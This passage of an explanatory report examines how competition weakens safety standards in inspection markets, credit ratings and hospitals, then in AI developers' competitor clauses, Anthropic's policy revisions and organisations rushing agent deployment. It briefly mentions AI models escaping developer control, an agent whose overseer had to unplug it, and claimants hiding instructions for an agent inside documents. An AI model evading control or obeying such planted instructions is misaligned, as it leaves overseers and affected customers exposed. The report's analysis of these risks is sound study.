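Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Unlike this damage, some mistakes made in a race to build AI would be irreversible.

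### Inspectors who compete for customers

Competition can do more direct harm when a customer pays for an inspection and wants a lenient one. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage will test their car's emissions, and the state fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, so a strict garage risked losing their repair business as well as their future tests.

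Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%. Only 7% of cars fail, so by the study's estimate, one extra competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

To check whether areas with more garages just had cleaner cars or more skilled mechanics, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when more garages were nearby. At ordinary garages, the effect appeared mainly in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as the others.

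*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and let new firms into 13 local markets between 2015 and 2024. The researchers followed the same vehicles at the same stations before and after a new firm opened, and used areas without a new firm for comparison. At existing stations, the share of older cars that passed the emissions test rose from about 90% to about 95%, so the share that failed fell by roughly half.

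Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new competitor opened. Existing stations knew it was coming and may have wanted a reputation for leniency by the time it arrived. This fits the point that a developer may lower its standards because of what it expects a rival to do. Air pollution also rose by about 20% in the affected areas, although that estimate is imprecise and the increase faded after two years.

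The Chilean study also helps explain why the effect in New York was so small. Most of the damage came when a station got its first competitor, and further competitors added much less. New York's garages already had plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied a similar method to Santiago, where drivers can choose from many stations, they found almost no effect either. A study of a crowded market can therefore make competition look harmless even if it did most of its damage years earlier.

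Inspections in Chile also became about 26% shorter, falling from roughly 25 minutes to 18 or 19. That alone could mean the stations became more efficient, just as a shorter AI safety test could be more efficient. It looks more suspicious because the same stations began passing more cars, but that doesn't prove that speed caused the leniency.

Strict supervision did not prevent any of this. Government agents visited stations every week without warning, and the ministry could cancel a firm's contract. Barahona and colleagues argue that enforcement becomes less effective when every firm misbehaves in the same way, because none stands out. They recommend having firms compete for the right to be the only inspector in an area.

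Carmakers themselves may behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions rules. The research used data on what cars actually emitted rather than laboratory results.

### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for its own rating and wants a good one, while investors rely on the rating to avoid losses. Standard & Poor's and Moody's long dominated this business, but a smaller competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

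*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to see how the two older agencies responded to competition. In industries where Fitch grew more, the older agencies' ratings went up and became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies with a risky rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safe one when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

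Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults equally well whether or not Fitch had grown in an industry, so Becker and Milbourn concluded that the ratings had got worse, rather than that defaults were harder to predict where Fitch grew. One explanation they offer is that an agency protects its reputation to earn profits later, so it has less reason to do so if a new competitor is going to take some of those profits.

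This finding is less secure than the ones about car inspections. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the growth of Fitch and found that the result depended on how they controlled for differences between industries. Fitch chose where to expand, whereas the Chilean government decided which areas would get another inspector, so it is harder to rule out that some other difference between industries affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings.

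### Where competition improved quality or left safety intact

Competition often makes products better. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which competition improved patients' health, on-time delivery and the range of goods in shops.

English hospitals are a useful case because England tried two kinds of competition between them. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital while the government fixed the prices, so hospitals could not attract patients by charging less. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied this reform in *Death by Market Power* (2013). Patients became less likely to die where hospitals faced more competition, and their treatment cost no more.

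In the 1990s, hospitals had instead negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that competition in this period shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see how long patients waited but knew much less about how many died, and hospitals seem to have shortened waits in ways that worsened the care buyers couldn't see.

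Fixed prices push companies to compete on whatever customers value, so they don't guarantee good results. Customers valued better care in the hospitals, but they valued an easy pass in New York's garages, where the price of emissions tests was also fixed.

The United States stopped controlling airlines' routes and fares after 1978, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall, although many people had feared that cheaper flights would be more dangerous. Aircraft were also improving and the government never stopped regulating safety, so the decline doesn't show that competition was harmless. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality*, published in 1990, examined 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially if they were small. Competition may therefore have put some pressure on safety, but not enough to reverse the general trend.

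### Who sees the quality, and who bears the harm

A common explanation for these mixed results is that competition lowers standards when customers can't see the quality of what they buy, or when somebody else suffers if it is bad. The table compares this explanation with the evidence:

| What competitors provide | Can the customer judge the quality? | Who bears most of the harm? | What more competition did |
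|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Yes, but many want an easy pass | People who breathe the air | More cars passed |
| Car safety tests in Chile | Partly | Drivers and others on the road | More cars passed, with no detectable rise in accidents |
| Credit ratings | Partly, but borrowers want a high rating | Investors | Ratings rose and became less accurate, though this is disputed |
| Protein structures | Yes, from public scores | Scientists who use or redo the work | Quality fell |
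| English hospitals with negotiated prices | Waiting times, but hardly death rates | Patients | Waits fell and deaths rose |
| English hospitals with fixed prices | Partly | Patients | Deaths fell |

Hidden quality explains well why competition affected waiting times and deaths differently in English hospitals. It doesn't explain lenient emissions tests, because drivers know which garages are lenient. The problem there is that other people breathe the pollution.

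Chile's safety tests fit this pattern less well. Drivers have good reason to care about their own brakes, yet competition raised the pass rate for safety about as much as it did for emissions. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers may have learned about faults even when their car passed, and then repaired them or driven more carefully. If so, drivers' concern for their own safety protected them from the consequences of a weak test without keeping the test strict.

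Protein structures are the biggest problem for the explanation, because competition made the work worse even though anyone can look up a structure's quality scores. Scientists could see that a rushed structure was poor, but the team that published first still got more of the credit.

All of these cases fit a slightly different explanation, which is that competition lowers a standard when the people who decide who wins don't reward it enough. They may be unable to see it, may not suffer when it is low, or may care more about who was first. This explanation is easier to fit to any result after the fact, so it needs testing on new cases, but it explains why making quality visible is not always enough.

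### How far this fits AI developers

AI developers face a mixture of these conditions. Their products' reliability resembles hospital care, which competition improved. But protection against catastrophes is more like an emissions test, because it mostly benefits people other than the customer.

Some customers may dislike a safeguard, just as drivers dislike failing an inspection. A filter that blocks dangerous requests will sometimes block harmless ones, and users can switch to a model that refuses less. Competition may therefore weaken precautions that customers notice and find inconvenient, as well as those they can't see.

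Publishing safety test results would help only if customers, investors or regulators rewarded the safer developer by enough to outweigh the advantage of releasing first. Otherwise, AI companies could rush their work even though their scores were public, as the structural biologists did.

A garage that passes a dirty car suffers almost none of the harm itself, whereas a large enough AI disaster could destroy the developer's business and kill its staff. That should make AI developers more careful, but the AI race experiment is a reason not to rely on it. Players chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when it could cost them everything they had earned in the race. However, they were playing for a few pounds, and people may behave very differently when their lives are at stake.

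An AI developer has even more reason to be lenient than a garage testing someone else's car or an agency rating someone else's debt, because it largely judges its own models and profits directly from their release. Outside testers are closer to the rating agencies, since they rely on the developer's goodwill for access to the model.

The number of developers is probably a poor measure of the competitive pressure on them. Several companies already compete to build the most capable models, and if AI resembles Chile's inspection markets, much of the damage would have come with the first serious competitor. Going from five developers to six might change very little, and researchers who studied that change could wrongly conclude that competition doesn't matter. A better test would follow a developer that had led its field alone and check whether its precautions weakened as a rival approached.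 The test would have to start well before the rival's first release, since the stations in Chile became more lenient months before they had any competitors.

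## How do rivals' actions enter a company's own safety rules?

Some safety frameworks have competitor clauses, which typically let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. If an attacker can already get help from the rival's model, a strict filter on the developer's own model may annoy customers without stopping the attack.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined these clauses. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much justification, and none of the six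 explained how it would make the comparison.

Companies word these rules very differently. Microsoft considers what its model adds to the tools people already have, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether its model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this would let two companies each release an equally dangerous model without either model counting as critical, because an attacker could always use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule.

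### What a company has to judge correctly

Before a company lowers a safeguard, it has to judge that a rival's model is as capable of causing harm as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguard would add little to the total risk.

Companies have difficulty judging even their own models' capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold by July 2026, although Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's confidential figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at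 both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

A company knows much less about a rival's model than about its own. It may have to rely on the rival's announcements, which can be exaggerated or can describe tests that differ from the company's. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, but this is much easier after release.

When Anthropic couldn't tell whether its Claude Opus 4 model needed stricter safeguards, it applied them as a precaution. If it overestimated the model's danger, the result was extra protection. But a company that overestimates the danger of a rival's model can treat that as a reason to remove some of its own safeguards.

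The rival's safeguards are harder still to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and an outsider who questions the model sees only some of its safeguards. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's reliably.

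Even if the company gets both of these judgements right, lowering its safeguards may still increase the total risk. Suppose a rival's model has no filter to stop it from helping with biological weapons, so the company removes its own. Removing it could help attackers who don't know that the rival's model would be useful, who find that model too hard to run, or who can do more with two models with different strengths than with either one alone.

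The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to such advice, whatever the first one does. The argument is probably weakest for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The two models might also make each other more dangerous.

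### Choosing what to compare with

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with what people can do without AI, with the models available in some past year, with its own previous model, or with a competitor's. Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, since the total risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate, but they worry about using competitors' models as the baseline.

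Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack would be 1% without AI. A rival's unprotected model has raised it to 2.8%, and releasing your own model without protection would raise it to 3%. Your model would add only 0.2 percentage points to the current risk, although the two models together would add 2 points to the risk without AI. If you release yours and the two are equally useful to attackers, the rival would also reduce the risk by only 0.2 points by protecting its model. Both companies can then truthfully say that protecting their own model would make little difference, and neither has much reason to do it first.

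Courts have dealt with a similar argument. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems would hold every operator liable. They might treat AI companies the same way, particularly a company that had recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor.

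Other industries, by contrast, use comparisons to set a minimum level of safety. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. An airline would have trouble using a competitor's worse safety record to persuade a regulator that it needed fewer precautions.

A fixed date prevents the baseline from moving. For example, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) depends on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. The policy suggests judging this against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Rivals' later releases therefore can't make a dangerous model look harmless under this test, although they can still affect what Anthropic decides to do about the model.

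### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways competitor clauses could erode standards. In the sudden one, a single company drops a safeguard, which gives every company with a competitor clause a reason to follow. The least responsible developer ends up setting the standard for the others.

Safety standards can erode gradually without any company being reckless. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each sets its safeguards to allow 5% more risk than the last release did. No single step would alarm anyone, but the increases compound. After ten releases, the allowed risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times its starting level, and after twenty it is about 2.65 times. If both companies had instead allowed 5% more risk than at a fixed starting date, it would still be only 5% higher, however many models they released.

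A sudden collapse in safety standards would probably show up as several companies weakening the same safeguard within a short time. In a gradual decline, every decision would look reasonable compared with the one before it, and only someone who had kept a record of the original standards would see the problem.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, ASL-3 to more dangerous ones, and Anthropic planned to define higher levels later. If a model was going to need safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's critical April 2026 blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

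That version already mentioned competitors, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was racing towards an imminent global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

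Anthropic also loosened the policy in this period without mentioning rivals. In October 2024, it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval made teams test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of malicious employee from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly didn't depend on theft. These may be good reasons, in which case the changes were adaptation. Mowshowitz is more suspicious and thinks some requirements changed when they became inconvenient.

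Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company hopes to promote the industry-wide measures but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

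In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions of the policy for GovAI. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. At higher capability levels, the old policy also required security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, but the new one makes this a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would argue in detail that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

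In return, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals against which it grades itself.

The most important change for races is to the starting point. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic will often be unable to tell how careful its rivals are, because this is hard to judge. In those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas under the old policy the strict ones did.

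Anthropic can still cite rivals to justify a decision, but it must explain its reasoning. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is relatively small, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

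Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when no rule required it, which it said had also been true under version 3.0. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, including those under California's SB 53. Anyone checking whether Anthropic's rules have weakened needs to read both, because a change to the voluntary policy may not change the company's legal duties.

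### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The new policy's promises about competitors are in its Appendix A, which sets out three scenarios:

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
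| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

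Under Anthropic's policy, a model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. In the policy's example, if a normal year of progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because it would fit two ninefold years into one.

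The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can take more precautions when its lead is longer. This promise also lapses if the company loses its lead. The second promise resembles the behaviour of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which stop if they can see that their rivals have stopped.

These two scenarios leave a large gap between them. If a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or of unknown strength, neither promise to delay applies. A single careless rival rules out the second scenario, since the evidence has to cover every competitor. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

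This gap may soon matter. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automation threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said in a published safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both can be true, because the safety report was about a particular model and the investor statement was about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or when they would arrive, so outsiders can't tell how close the scenarios in Appendix A are.

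### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic describes its problem as one of collective action. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. If a careful developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It changed its rule because of what rivals might do, much as inspection stations in Chile became more lenient before their new competitors opened.

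The argument relies on two assumptions that are hard to check. One is that rivals would continue at nearly full speed if Anthropic paused. The models discussed earlier give different results on this, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a credible commitment to slow down can slow others. The other is that Anthropic's safety research and example do more good than its presence in the race does harm. Its chief executive acknowledges this tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

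Competition was one reason for the rewrite. Another, Anthropic (2026) explained in announcing it, was that the company's thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The unclear evidence made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

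Some of the planned safeguards may also have been impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites research by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A pause until such a safeguard was in place could have lasted indefinitely.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives another reason, which is that the old rules put pressure on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

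Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its highest automation threshold fits this account, because meeting the threshold no longer required a pause by then. But it is weak evidence, because Anthropic might have made the same statement under the old policy. The statement appeared in a share prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks and commercial reasons to advertise fast progress.

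### The critics' replies

Many of the critics agree that the old promise was unworkable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had dismissed a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

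Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the exception for competitors was there from the start. Mowshowitz replies that the exception used to be for emergencies. He sees a much larger change in Anthropic's willingness to cross a dangerous threshold first, when it can't argue that a rival has already created most of the risk.

In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy sets no conditions a company must meet before releasing a model. A company can frankly report that a model is dangerous and still release it. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm the public and governments less than a pause would.

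Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they prefer the open change. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

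Their worry about other companies is the one most relevant to a race to the bottom. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the company best known for promising to pause says that such promises are unrealistic, other developers have an excuse to weaken theirs, and may not copy the Risk Reports meant to compensate.

Anthropic's later conduct complicates the criticism. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day, Amodei proposed legislation that would slow all frontier developers, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused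 for an extended period at significant cost, but this pause began only days ago, so it is too early to tell whether it meets that condition.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise, so that change did not by itself erode its safety standards. They would erode if the company later left out a safeguard because of what a rival had done.

### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses differ

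OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind introduced one in February 2025 and rewrote it that September. The table compares them with the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy:

| Framework | How rivals can affect safeguards | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
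| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a rival has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable protection | Rigorously confirm this, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security may fall if public models are about as capable and have weaker security | No equivalent of OpenAI's conditions in the passages that Williams and colleagues quote |
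| Anthropic, July 2026 | Safeguards must rise if all relevant rivals are careful, or if none is close | Strong or clear evidence about rivals |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of those that allow a company to lower its safeguards. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, whereas Anthropic's old clause could apply to a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should also prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. Their safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful developer, but no further.

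That protection depends on accurate measurement. Suppose two companies start with equally strong safeguards and take turns adjusting them. On each turn, a company underestimates its rival's safeguards by 10% and sets its own 5% above that estimate. The first adjustment leaves that company's safeguards at 94.5% of their original strength (1.05 × 0.9). The tenth leaves the adjusting company's at 57%, even though each company believed on every turn that it was being more careful than its rival. Real companies would sometimes overestimate instead, but Williams and colleagues expect bias toward underestimation, since companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

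Google DeepMind's earlier clause was broader. In February 2025, the company wrote that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still argued that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept the option of weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

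The case for a company comparing itself with competitors is strongest for security against the theft of model weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one for free. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison for security when the other model is openly available, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may use it for other safeguards. The argument is much weaker when a rival offers its model only through its own service, because the rival can later cut off an attacker or add a filter, while nobody can recall stolen weights.

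## How does competition weaken safeguards among organisations that adopt AI?

A developer may test its model thoroughly but have little control over what adopters connect it to. Adopters include companies, government agencies and armed forces. They rarely compete for a single prize and worry more about being late, because a competitor that automates successfully can charge less and an enemy that does so might win a war.

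### How the pressure builds

Suppose an insurer hears that a competitor is settling claims with an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. The insurer doesn't know whether the agent works well, but if it does, the insurer will lose customers by waiting. So its managers want their own agent by spring.

The security team would normally spend three months on a review. It has to find out which records the agent could leak, and what happens when a claimant hides instructions to it inside a document. Managers can see what each week of delay costs, whereas the benefit of the review is a breach that never happens. They give the team three weeks. (Some reviews are slow only because of paperwork, and shortening those would be adaptation.)

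An agent is also more useful when it has more access. If it must ask a person before every payment, it saves little time, so a hurried team may let it read every file and pay claims unsupervised. Even specialists can misjudge how much access is safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* relays an account by Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, of temporarily losing control of her own AI agent and having to run to unplug the computer. One person's mishap can't show how often organisations give agents broad access before checking them, or whether competition is the reason.

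With so little time, the insurer relies on the vendor's assurance that the model is safe. The vendor may believe this, but it tested the model without connecting it to the insurer's payment system. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, 2025) that nobody can assess a system's safety apart from its use. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no equivalent test exists for vehicles in general.

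A year later, the staff who used to settle claims have left, and other software depends on the agent's output. Fixing a flaw that would have delayed the launch by a month now means stopping all claims. A promise to finish the review after launch is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the reviewers may find the same flaw but the managers have more reason to leave it unfixed.

### When skipping the review pays

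The table gives invented annual profits, in millions of dollars, for two firms deciding whether to finish a security review before deploying an agent. Firm A's profit comes first.

| | Firm B finishes its review | Firm B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A finishes its review | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| Firm A skips it | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

If two firms both finish the review before deploying AI, each earns 10. A firm that deploys first gains 3, and the late one loses 5 because some customers leave and others demand lower prices. Skipping the review adds a 10% chance of a breach that would cost the firm 40, so the added risk costs 4 on average.

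Firm A does better by finishing its review if firm B finishes too (a payoff of 10 rather than 9), but it does better by skipping if firm B skips (6 rather than 5). Skipping therefore becomes firm A's best choice once it thinks firm B is more than 50% likely to skip. Players in the AI race experiment behaved similarly, taking more risks just after a rival had.

Suppose the vendor's assurances persuade both firms that the added chance of a breach is only 5%. The expected loss from skipping then seems to be 2 instead of 4. Each firm expects 11 from skipping alone and 8 if both skip, so it skips regardless of what the other does. If the true chance is still 10%, they end up with 6 each on average, when they could have had 10 each if neither had skipped.

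Firms can reach the same result without misjudging anything. If customers bear half the cost of a breach, skipping really costs each firm only 2. With these numbers, a firm always skips if its own expected cost is below 3 and never skips if it is above 5. Between 3 and 5, the decision depends on what the firm expects its rival to do.

### American companies and cheap Chinese models

Pressure to cut costs can have similar effects even when nobody is trying to be first. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published the findings of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. They attribute the trend to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

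In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. At that rate, a company could cut a $1 million bill for such tasks to $20,000. A competitor that kept paying the full price would have to justify the expense to its customers or shareholders. Krikorian's figure is an upper estimate, and Mozilla has long promoted open-source software.

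Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, sees a familiar pattern in which companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost", as he told Smalley for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025) had already described security worries as secondary to cost and ease of use.

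The companies gave the committees a less damning account, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It runs them on servers in the United States, which the committees agreed substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash, the food delivery company, downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and approved the ones it put to wider use. Both companies chose a cheaper supplier, but that alone doesn't show that either lowered its standard.

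The chairmen warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that common tests miss. If so, a company could complete its usual security review and still take on a hidden risk. They also worry about national dependence on Chinese technology, and no single company would bear most of the resulting harm.

Customers further along the supply chain may not know that a product contains a model they should review. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A company with a strict policy on Chinese models could have unknowingly broken it by buying Cursor and relying on Anysphere's assurances. To prevent this, the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

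The situation of organisations that adopt AI has been compared to that of American carriers that bought telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

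DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded if the developer changes its terms, although it may lose access to newer versions. Finding the models could be harder than replacing them, because people can modify and rename a model before building it into another product. The chairmen were arguing for a national programme to build American open-weight models, and they examined only three companies closely.

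### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has been unusually direct about accepting more risk to keep up. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

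Hegseth ordered staff to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing, certification and security authorisations among possible "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Staff must track how quickly the leading projects deploy AI. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions.

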